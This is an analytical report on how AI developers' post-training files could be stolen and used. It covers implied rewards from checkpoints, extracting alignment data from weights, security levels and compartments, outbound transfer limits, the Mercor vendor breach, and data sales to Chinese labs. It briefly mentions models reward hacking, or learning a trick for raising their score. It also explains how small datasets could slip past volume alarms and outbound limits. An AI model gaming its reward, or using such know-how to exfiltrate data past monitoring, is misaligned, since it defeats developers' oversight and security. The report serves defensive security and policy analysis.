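Suppose training made the first response 20 times as likely as before and halved the probability of the second. The natural logarithms of those ratios are 3.00 and −0.69, a difference of 3.69. If β was 0.1, the first response earned 0.37 more reward. Without knowing β, the thief could tell which response the developer preferred and how the reward gaps between responses compare, but not their true size. The thief also couldn't compare rewards across prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

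The equation is exact only if the final model is the best possible policy for a single reward with a KL penalty. Real post-training has several stages with different data, and Olmo 3's RL had no KL penalty. The ratio between a base model and a finished one therefore mixes the effects of every stage. Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after RL gives a cleaner result because it leaves out the other stages.

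Feng and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose score on AIME 2024 had risen from 28.5 to 51.3 through RL. They trained other models using the ratio between its checkpoints from before and after RL as the reward. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 48.3 to 58.3, a 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7 to 63.1, and Qwen3-4B from 72.5 to 77.6. The two larger models started out better than the model that supplied the reward. When the 7-billion-parameter model imitated that weaker model instead, its score fell to about 50.

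Training Qwen3-1.7B this way took about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Another team needed at least a week on 32 GPUs, or 5,376 GPU-hours, to get a comparable result from RL on the same model. Anyone who had to run RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model first would save less, since that step took Feng and colleagues about 5,100 GPU-hours in a similar experiment. A thief with both checkpoints could skip it. Old checkpoints could therefore help an attacker improve a newer and stronger model, the kind of benefit that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate with know-how.

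The implied reward becomes unreliable when the student writes text that both checkpoints assign low probability to. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8 when trained on the first 2,000 tokens of each response and 45.6 when trained on the first 6,000, probably because the ratio was less reliable later in the response. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) notes that the ratio can also be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write.

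An attacker can also overoptimise the implied reward. Yang and colleagues found that giving it 25 per cent more weight than in standard distillation helped a student beat its teacher by 48.0 to 46.0 on the four competitions, but 50 per cent more weight could make training unstable and the results worse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why language models make poor reward models when used in this way. A developer's real reward model would probably still be worth stealing for open-ended tasks, because all the successful transfers above concern mathematics.

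### Training data recovered from weights

Weights also contain traces of their training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in a chat to extract this data. These markers usually first appear in post-training. Given only the markers that open a user's turn, OLMo 2 generated a complete prompt and answer, often very close to an example in its SFT data.

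The researchers measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to a real training example was at least 0.95. Comparing the texts character by character would have found at most a tenth as many matches, because the samples often differed from the training examples in small details, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

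They then collected about 930,000 of these samples, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them in place of the original SFT data to train OLMo 2 7B. The new model averaged 49.7 on eight tests, compared with 50.9 for a model trained on the original data. It did better on school mathematics (78.5 against 73.8) but much worse at following precise instructions (50.3 against 66.2), perhaps because too few of the samples covered that skill.

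The method also worked on a model trained with RL, which is more surprising because RL doesn't directly train a model to repeat its prompts. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 57,000 mathematics problems, then used it to generate a set of new problems and answers of the same size. A second copy of the base model, trained only on the generated set, did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests.

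The researchers did not necessarily recover whole datasets. In a smaller sample, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892, below their threshold, so much of the material was probably new writing in the same style. They also didn't compare it with ordinary OLMo 2 answers to public prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from distillation. A thief with the weights could control the markers, which customers of a closed model normally can't do.

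*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for choosing public texts to substitute for the hidden training data. The method needs both the base and the final weights. It works out how training on each text would change the base weights, then picks a set whose combined effect would move them towards the final weights. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen texts scored 65.6 per cent, one trained on the selected texts scored 80.1, and one trained on the real data scored 88.3. The selected texts therefore closed 64 per cent of the gap between random texts and the real data. They closed 41 per cent on a task with 14 categories and 33 per cent on film reviews.

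These were simple classification tasks with a small, old model, so they are a poor guide to how well the method would recover a modern post-training mix. Neither study shows how to recover the software of a simulated workplace or the hidden tests behind a coding task, which a model may have learned to pass without seeing them.

### Combined thefts

The final weights would make the stored reasoning traces and preference pairs nearly redundant, because an attacker could have the model write new traces and could sample several answers to build new pairs. The stored versions would still save some work, and they might include responses from models the developer never released.

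Tasks, verifiers and rubrics would be more useful with the final weights, because the stolen model would be strong enough to learn from them. A stolen reward model would also score outputs from the policy it was made for. With enough compute, the attacker could continue the developer's training from where it stopped, as the Olmo team did with its own model to make Olmo 3.1 Think.

An attacker who had the base weights as well as the post-training files would avoid most of the problems that come from using the files on the wrong model. DeepSeek's own base model, for example, nearly matched R1's reasoning after SFT alone. The attacker would still have to pay for the training, and would also need the RL files to match R1 at chat.

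A stolen base model could stay useful for a long time. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone. If they are right, an attacker with that base model could have used each new set of stolen post-training files on the model it was made for.

Intermediate checkpoints would also help the attacker. Yang and colleagues distilled an RL-trained model into a smaller one, and got better results when they also used the teacher's checkpoint from before RL. A developer that trains separate specialists would have a pair of checkpoints, from before and after RL, for each field. *PoEM* (2026) describes a way to approximate a new reward by combining the implied rewards of several trained models, using a small set of example responses to set the proportions.

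### The files compared

The times and shelf lives below are rough estimates. The times assume that the attacker already has a good open base model, access to GPUs and people who have done this kind of training before. The shelf life of the final weights is how long open models have recently taken to catch up with the best closed ones, which they do sooner on public benchmarks than on private ones.

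| File | Time to first use | Compute still needed | Dependence on the base model | Shelf life | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Hours to days | Enough to run the model | None | Four to ten months as a leading model, longer as a teacher | The architecture, some training data and, with an earlier checkpoint, an implied reward |
| Base weights | Weeks | All of post-training | None | Possibly several generations of finished models | How much of the developer's lead comes from pretraining |
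| Reasoning traces and demonstrations | Days | Thousands of dollars for a 32B model | High for knowledge, lower for format and method | Months for responses, years for prompts | How the developer's model works through problems |
| Preference dataset | Days with DPO, weeks with RL | Little for DPO, much more for RL | Moderate, as pairs suit some models better than others | Months for responses, years for prompts | What the developer trained its model to avoid |
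| Reward model | Days for best-of-n, weeks for RL | Several times the normal cost of each answer, or a full RL run | Low for best-of-n, often high for RL | Until the policy changes too much or a free one is better | The biases of its parent model, and sometimes most of that model's weights |
| Verifiers, tasks and environments | Weeks | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars for RL | High, because the model must sometimes succeed | Until models solve the tasks nearly every time | The skills and tools the developer is working on |
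| Rubrics | Weeks | RL plus a grader model | Moderate | Years where professional standards change slowly | Experts' criteria for good work |

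## How developers store and guard these files

A developer can keep its final weights on a few servers and let people use the model remotely. Preference data, graders, tasks and traces are harder to confine, because a training run needs several of them at once and people have to keep opening them to find mistakes and try new mixes of data.

### Where the files sit during training

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning (RL) stage connected prompts, reference answers, test cases and a grader model to 28 machines. A closed developer's run needs the same kinds of parts, and in ordinary machine-learning practice they end up in different places:

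- Datasets go into cloud storage as large files of text records. Each training job copies or streams the records it needs, and researchers take samples and working copies to test new mixes.
- Reward models and grader models run on GPUs beside the training job and score responses as they arrive. A working copy stays in those machines' memory for as long as the run lasts, in addition to the saved checkpoint.
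- Verifiers, test suites, rubrics and simulated workplaces are mostly software or short documents, so engineers keep them in code repositories and edit copies of their own.
- Reasoning traces and agent sessions build up in logs and in experiment trackers, the dashboards where researchers compare runs. Researchers read sample responses there next to their scores, because a rising score alone doesn't show whether the model is cheating.

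Closed developers disclose little about how they store and guard these files. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic listed models that it uses only internally, including some that produce training data and some that generate preference scores for RL. The company also keeps a large volume of transcripts from its human feedback work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run for 11 months on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. When Anthropic found the fault, it used the stored transcripts to have Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period.

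Closed developers generally do not disclose where they store each file, how many employees can read it, how long they keep old versions, or whether a dataset gets the same protection as the weights trained on it. For a Stanford University transparency report, Anthropic described its training data by source, naming web crawling, licensing and generation by models. Some of the secrecy makes sense. Anthropic redacted the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its current protections. But outsiders can compare only the published rules, and actual practices may be better or worse.

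### Why more people need access

Very few people need to read a model's weights. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes copying difficult. Even at the second of the report's five security levels, the weights stay on servers and off laptops.

Datasets are different because people have to read them to improve them. Someone must look at a preference pair to judge whether its label is right, and at a failed test to see whether the model or the test was wrong. This work involves researchers who choose the training mix, staff who write instructions for annotators, engineers who repair environments and investigators who look for reward hacking. Safety staff need access too. Anthropic, for instance, checked a representative sample of its post-training data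 and rewards against its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. AI agents now do a growing share of this work and need access to the same files.

Contractors greatly increase the number of people who handle this data. The Next Web reports that most of the 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with a model, and that outside vendors vetted them. A contractor would normally see only a small part of the data. But vendors can hold large parts of a dataset before the developer receives it, and one vendor, Mercor, has had a breach.

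### Copying times and outbound limits

Size gives weights a protection that most of the other files lack. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Several terabytes take a long time to copy over a slow connection, and the company has a chance to notice and block an unusually large transfer. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network.

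The time needed to copy a file is

$$t = \frac{8S}{b}$$

where S is the file's size in bytes and b is the speed of the connection in bits per second. Anthropic does not publish its limit, so the times below assume 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection.

| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning traces of 6,000 tokens | 24 MB | 2 seconds |
| Half a million expert comparisons | 2.5 GB | 3 minutes |
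| One million preference pairs | 8 GB | 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek's training examples for R1 | 17 GB | 23 minutes |
| Olmo 3's 32B weights | 64.5 GB | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter reward model | 470 GB | 10 hours |
| Weights of a larger model | 1 TB | 22 hours |

The figure for a million preference pairs is based on 8 kilobytes per pair, or about 2,000 tokens for the prompt and both responses. Pairs with long reasoning traces would be larger. But ordinary compression shrinks text much more than trained weights, so the real size gap between datasets and weights is probably wider.

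Lowering the limit slows every file by the same factor, so the terabyte of weights always takes 125 times as long to copy as the preference pairs. To make copying the weights take 30 days, a developer has to set the limit at about 3.1 megabits per second, and the preference pairs can still leave in under six hours. For the pairs to take 30 days, the limit would have to be about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem and far too slow for ordinary work.

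Alarms based on volume have the same weakness. A terabyte leaving a secure environment should trigger an alarm, while 8 gigabytes could look like a routine transfer. Large reward models are an exception, because they are big enough for an outbound limit to slow a thief down. But the limit helps only if the developer keeps these models in the same environment as the final weights.

Size does not protect rubrics and annotator instructions, which may be only a few pages long. A person who has worked with them for months could remember the main points. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable a piece of know-how is and how easy it is to defend.

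### What Anthropic's safety rules cover

Anthropic's published safety rules focus on model weights. Its stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, from stealing the weights of its more capable models. Anthropic's May 2025 report leaves other intellectual property to the company's wider security programme and doesn't describe how that programme treats training data.

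ASL-3 also excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. For a dataset, the equivalent group would be everyone who works with it, and an insider would have less data to copy than one stealing weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds of capability or use and the protections for each. Three of the entries mention theft of model weights, but none mentions theft of datasets or reward models, although one includes a plan to check training data against Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, similarly counts unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

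This focus suits the policies' main purpose of preventing catastrophes, because a thief could run a stolen dangerous model without the developer's safeguards but might never manage to build one from a stolen dataset. The policies are less suited to preventing a competitor from catching up, because stealing many smaller files could help a competitor a great deal.

Some of Anthropic's controls cover more than weights. By February 2026 it required a second employee to approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources", but it didn't list those resources. The May 2025 report also says the company may eventually have to move its weights and other key assets to networks with no outside connection.

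Whether a reward model counts as weights is open to interpretation. Anthropic defines weights as the trained numerical parameters that embody an AI's intelligence and capabilities, and a reward model's file consists of trained parameters. However, the company applies ASL-3 to models that could give an attacker with full access meaningful help with its priority threats. A standard reward model returns only a number, so it might seem harmless in a test even if it keeps nearly all the parameters of a model that needs ASL-3.

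Anthropic's February inventory doesn't give the security level of the models that generate preference scores. It groups them with other internal and research models, and says that none of the models in that category has capabilities beyond Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model. A developer could set the security level according to a file's origin, so that any model built from protected weights keeps the same protection unless someone shows that it doesn't need it.

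### The gap between RAND's two frameworks

RAND's two reports are the most detailed public guides to protecting AI developers' secrets, but neither fully covers post-training files. The 2024 report covers only the theft of frontier models' weights. It describes the confidentiality of training data and source code as important but outside its scope, partly because developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and so have less exclusive control over it.

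That reasoning fits pretraining text better than post-training data, because a developer may be the only organisation with a given set of preference labels or hidden tests, particularly if its own staff made them. The reasoning still applies to material from a vendor that keeps a copy or sells something similar to other labs.

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers algorithmic insights, which they define as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that improve AI systems. They exclude weights and raw datasets. But their examples include new ways to clean and select data, methods for generating synthetic instructions, and the training of verifiers, by which they mean separate models that judge proposed solutions to structured tasks such as step-by-step mathematics. They also say that small, carefully chosen datasets can make a model much more reliable in a particular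 field. Their definition therefore covers the method for building such a dataset but apparently not the finished dataset.

The table below applies the two definitions to each kind of file. Several entries are judgement calls, because neither report covers post-training files one by one.

| File | 2024 framework for weights | 2026 framework for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Covered | Not covered |
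| Reward model | Covered if it counts as a frontier model | Training method covered, file not covered |
| Preference dataset | Not covered | Collection method covered, labels not covered |
| Reasoning traces | Not covered | Methods for making and selecting them covered, text not covered |
| Verifier code | Not covered | Covered if it contains a novel method |
| Tasks and reference answers | Not covered | Probably not covered |
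| Rubrics | Not covered | Unclear, since they are both data and written know-how |

A developer can apply either report's measures to any file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide what is sensitive, and they expect some to protect weights and insights at different levels, for example by aiming for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Such a developer would have no obvious level for a preference dataset. If staff treated it as ordinary data, it could be less protected than either the weights or the insights.

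### A data-curation team at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before. The main tool is the compartment, a group of people and files that outsiders can't enter without permission. Their example is Dr Chen, who works on the data-curation team of an imaginary AI company. Another team has found a training recipe that saves much computing power, and Dr Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data so that her team can decide what to collect next.

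| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | None in particular | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. |
| 1 | Amateurs | She signs in and reads the full recipe in the other team's repository, as any employee could. |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | She can't open the repository. Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. |
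| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A member of the other team writes a summary without the recipe's techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these teams. |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Two people approve the request. The summary carries a mark unique to her copy, and software restricts any document she bases on it. |
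| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | She doesn't know who is on the other team. Staff carry a reviewed summary between isolated buildings on a storage device, under a two-person rule. |

At level 1, an attacker who took over Dr Chen's account could read the complete recipe. At level 4, an attacker with full control of her team's servers still could not read the other team's stored files, because those use separate encryption keys.

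However, the example concerns a recipe that the data-curation team needs to know about, not the files the team itself holds. An attacker who controlled the team's servers could still take any data stored there in readable form. To limit that loss, the developer would also have to divide the data, for instance by storing medical comparisons separately from coding tasks.

Summaries also work less well for data than for recipes. Dr Chen could do her job with a summary, but a model has to train on the full text of a preference dataset. Most of the people who run the training job don't need to read that text, which suggests giving read access to the job instead of its operators, and assembling the separate parts of a dataset only when the job starts. Level 3 includes a measure of this kind for insight data.

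### What the defences cost researchers

Compartments can hide effects that researchers need to see. When the Olmo team added one set of instruction-following examples, the model became much better at following precise instructions but worse at coding. A team that could see only the instruction data and its own test scores would have missed the drop in coding ability. Sharing test results across compartments would solve part of this problem, but someone would still need to see the examples from both fields to work out why they conflicted. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments can't work in any other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this restriction particularly difficult for AI research.

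Short-lived access disrupts daily work less. At Anthropic, permissions to use weights expire automatically, and the most privileged cloud accounts require a new sign-in every hour. RAND's level 4 adds working copies of sensitive data that become unreadable after a set time or at the end of a project.

An hour is still long enough to copy 45 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second, more than twice the size of the training file for R1. Anthropic therefore also rejects requests for sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Expiring access is more of a nuisance when a researcher wants to repeat an old experiment or trace a model's fault back to its data, since either job may require the exact version of a file used in training. RL runs can also last for weeks, so the training job may need lasting access even if no person has it.

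A developer can give each person or team a copy of a file with its own hidden mark, which can help identify whose copy leaked but can't prevent a theft. The developer can also circulate slightly altered versions of a recipe or setting and watch for them elsewhere. These methods work best if the thief publishes or sells the file, because a thief who only trains on it might never show it to anyone.

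Training on a marked file could still leave evidence. Barbero and colleagues got open models to repeat examples close to those in their post-training data, so an invented example with unusual wording might reappear in the output of a thief's model. But if the marks affect training, two researchers with different copies are not running quite the same experiment. Marks in a part of the file that training ignores would avoid this problem but would leave no trace in the thief's model.

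A developer can protect graders and hidden tests by running grading as a separate service. The researcher's training job sends the service a response and gets back a score, without receiving the reward model, the rubric or the tests. This is close to RAND's advice for weights and is probably the best fit for RL. It doesn't help in the same way with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, because the training software has to read the examples.

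The service has to be fast, because delays leave expensive GPUs idle. When a model suddenly improves, researchers also need to read its responses and the grader's reasons, as well as the score, to find out whether it has learned the task or a trick for raising its score. Some people will need access to the system's internals, though far fewer than would have it if every team had a copy.

Hiding a grader's files doesn't prevent misuse of its scores. Someone with a stolen account could submit responses and use the scores to label a new preference dataset. A limit on requests would be hard to set because legitimate training uses so many. In DeepSeek's RL experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, the model wrote over five million responses, so a thief who wanted half a million scores would need less than a tenth of one run's traffic.

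In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that some of its vendors' workers had used a security flaw to get an API key, The Next Web reports. The key let them use models their jobs didn't require, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but workers had been able to get access this way for several weeks.

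Better records could help developers detect thefts too small to trigger a volume alarm. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such a system might flag an employee who opened a dataset unrelated to their project. The records would also need strong protection if they included responses from training runs.

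Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to add little burden and level 3 to impose noticeable constraints. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, with travel restrictions, limits on remote work and, at level 5, possibly living quarters on site. The 20 experts they consulted strongly agreed on the need for compartments and for protection against insiders. The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity, though supporters generally accepted that the burden was heavy and critics accepted that the security need was real.

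In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, without concentrating on the physical security that a real version would need. It plans to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon. Those systems need the weights but not the preference data, rubrics or training tasks, so the move would do little to protect the files that researchers open every day.

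## Data vendors: breaches and open sale

A developer's network controls don't protect copies of its data that other companies hold. Specialist firms called data vendors make much of the material used in post-training. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to compare responses, write worked solutions and rubrics, and build simulated workplaces. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde (2025) estimated that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on this service.

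Four US data vendors hold more than 75 per cent of the market, according to an industry count that Dagher (2026) cites in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an opinion piece in Lawfare. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in a single year and Scale AI $870 million, according to *Feeding the machine*.

The large vendors therefore hold work for several competing developers at once and learn what each one lacks. According to Dagher, a lab usually runs experiments, finds what its model still can't do, and orders new workplaces, better graders or different experts to fill the gap. Anyone who could read those orders would know where the model was weak.

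Developers worried about data vendors exposing their information even when nobody had broken in. After Meta took a stake in Scale AI in 2025, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale, according to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Meta's rivals feared that Meta would learn about their strategy and technology through Scale.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers attacked Mercor, the vendor that had trained a Qwen model on its own office tasks. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

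The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised a widely used security scanner and obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login. On 27 March the group used that login to publish two versions of the library with hidden code that collected passwords and access keys. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes.

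Mercor said that it was one of thousands of companies affected and that an outside forensic investigation was under way, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP despite the use of the Lapsus$ name.

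The table separates what Mercor had confirmed about the breach by early April from what the hackers had claimed, because accounts often mix the two.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Hackers took as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records | Lapsus$ | Mercor didn't answer Fortune's questions about it |
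| The haul was 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents | Court filings and the hackers | Unconfirmed |
| The gang held workplace chat messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems | Lapsus$, which published samples | The samples appeared to show this |
| The haul included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects | Reports circulating online | Unconfirmed |

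The three itemised parts add up to about 4.15 terabytes, which accounts for the whole claimed haul, and none is listed as customers' training data. But the hackers could still have taken some. A million preference pairs would fill about 8 gigabytes, or 0.2 per cent of four terabytes, and could easily be in the database or stored beside the code. Chat messages and tickets might also contain rubrics, instructions to annotators or a customer's comments on a failed batch.

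If the list is accurate, most of the data by volume was personal material with no obvious use in post-training. The Next Web reports that it may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers, and that a class action against Mercor began on 1 April.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated how the breach might have exposed its proprietary training data, and said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic had made no public comment. WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026), which broke the story, explained that labs guard this training data because it can reveal how they train their models. It also said it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

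How much the breach would help a competitor depends on which files the hackers got. The Next Web suggests that it may have exposed criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies, and argues that these are harder to copy than a dataset. Skywork's experiment with annotators lends this some support, because labels made under the full written protocol improved its reward model far more than labels made without one. A few pages of a customer's instructions might therefore be worth more to a competitor than a large file of comparisons, while source code for a recruitment platform would be worth much less.

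It would be hard to prove that somebody had trained on the files. A model trained on them might repeat an unusual prompt that the developer recognised, but to look for such prompts, the developer would have to know which of its prompts were in the files.

The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models. Meta's pause was still in force in July, when *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation and had bought an AI-training start-up.

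Most of Mercor's customers evidently kept paying. They may have investigated and found they had lost little, or they may have had no better vendor to switch to. Dagher argues that developers can't easily leave the few vendors with the necessary experience, so the revenue figures are weak evidence about what the hackers took.

### Sales to Chinese developers

A competitor can also buy this kind of material. In August 2026 Forbes reported an estimate that China's six biggest AI labs together spend roughly $500 million a year on American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the estimate came from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that Forbes gave no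 separate figure for RL environments.

If the estimate is right, the six labs spend an average of about $83 million a year each with US vendors, around a twelfth of what Hovde estimated for a leading lab. The comparison is rough because the two figures are a year apart and Chinese labs also buy from Chinese vendors. Still, it suggests that these labs have bought much less expert data than the American ones, even though little in US law prevents them from buying more.

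Some vendors earn little from Chinese customers. Roko's Basilisk puts the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2 per cent, which is at most $12 million, since Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million. But AfterQuery, a younger vendor, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Tencent's list of the training data it wanted covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

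In November, the publication ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' summary of its investigation: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence and the kind of work varied, so the list does not establish that all nine sold RL environments. ChinaTalk had data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier seen messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested purchases, but did not learn what Alibaba bought.

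ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or other harmful uses, but it did not establish that the vendors had sold any such environments. It cautioned that training on ordinary coding tasks doesn't necessarily teach a model to attack computer systems.

Accounts differ on how much Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, relies on outside data vendors. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge AI played a large part in Kimi's progress, but a data vendor told the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人Pro, in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), that Moonshot seldom buys from outside. The same article reports that DeepSeek employs staff specifically to buy data, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are all buying more this year. Neither account of Moonshot is conclusive, because SemiAnalysis presented its claim as a belief and a vendor might not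 know about a rival's contracts.

In December the vendors began to argue publicly about these sales. Куликова, citing Forbes, reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it has such customers but said they bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

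Foody's figure is lower than the 2 per cent for the second quarter, though the two may cover different periods. His critics have commercial reasons to attack Mercor. In February, Mercor had offered Micro1's employees signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million to join it, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Mercor doesn't appear to be retreating from the Chinese market. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

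It matters a great deal to OpenAI or Anthropic whether a Chinese customer gets the same tasks and rubrics they paid for or only similar ones. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that a lab and a vendor design some datasets together for that lab alone, while the vendor may deliver others to several buyers if the contracts allow it. Vendors may also adapt an environment for another customer, and the adapted version could keep much of the original design. Only someone who had seen the contracts and both versions could judge whether the first customer had lost anything.

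### The law on selling training data

US export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China, but almost no US law limits sales of training data. The closest is a Justice Department programme, in place since 2025, that stops American companies from selling bulk personal data, such as people's locations or genomes, to China. Dagher notes that it expressly excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets. It would normally not cover a simulated accounting department or a rubric for marking a legal memo.

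Dagher wants the president to extend the programme to training data. The new rule would ban direct sales to listed Chinese AI developers, and vendors would have to find out who owns any other customer and what it will train. These checks would be easier for vendors, which have few customers, than for a company with millions of users. Under existing law, employees who reported violations could claim 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. The rule would not apply to datasets and environments open to the public, partly to avoid conflict with constitutional protection for speech.

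Others have proposed milder measures. Hovde suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, should monitor the international annotation market. One of her concerns is that a foreign investor in a US vendor might get access to valuable American data through the investment. Scale's customers had a similar fear after the Meta deal.

Representative Michael McCaul wants data vendors to choose between Chinese customers and the US government. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports his complaint that four vendors said to work with Chinese labs, Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, also supply the Pentagon. Pressure to limit sales grew in October, when a new report warned that they endanger national security and US technological leadership, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to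 China* (Christensen, 2026). A bipartisan bill from the same month addresses another route, the large-scale collection of outputs through an API. It would have the government's standards institute write guidance on countering this, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

China may restrict the trade. Dagher cites reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of their key training data abroad.

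Under a US ban, Chinese labs could still buy from other sellers. Australia's Appen, one of the oldest labelling companies, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo in The Information. China's own vendors are also attracting money. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Dagher accepts that some data would still get through but argues that raising Chinese labs' costs would be an improvement. That is reasonable, but a ban would also give those labs a stronger motive to steal what they could no longer buy.

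### What the material costs

Vendors rarely publish prices, but interviews and press reports have revealed a few. The dollar amounts for China below assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website for training agents | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a workplace chat program such as Slack | About $300,000 | Epoch AI, cited by Dagher |
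| Any environment sold to one buyer only | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Dagher |
| One record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–440) | 硅星人Pro |
| One record of a complete workplace task, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 硅星人Pro |

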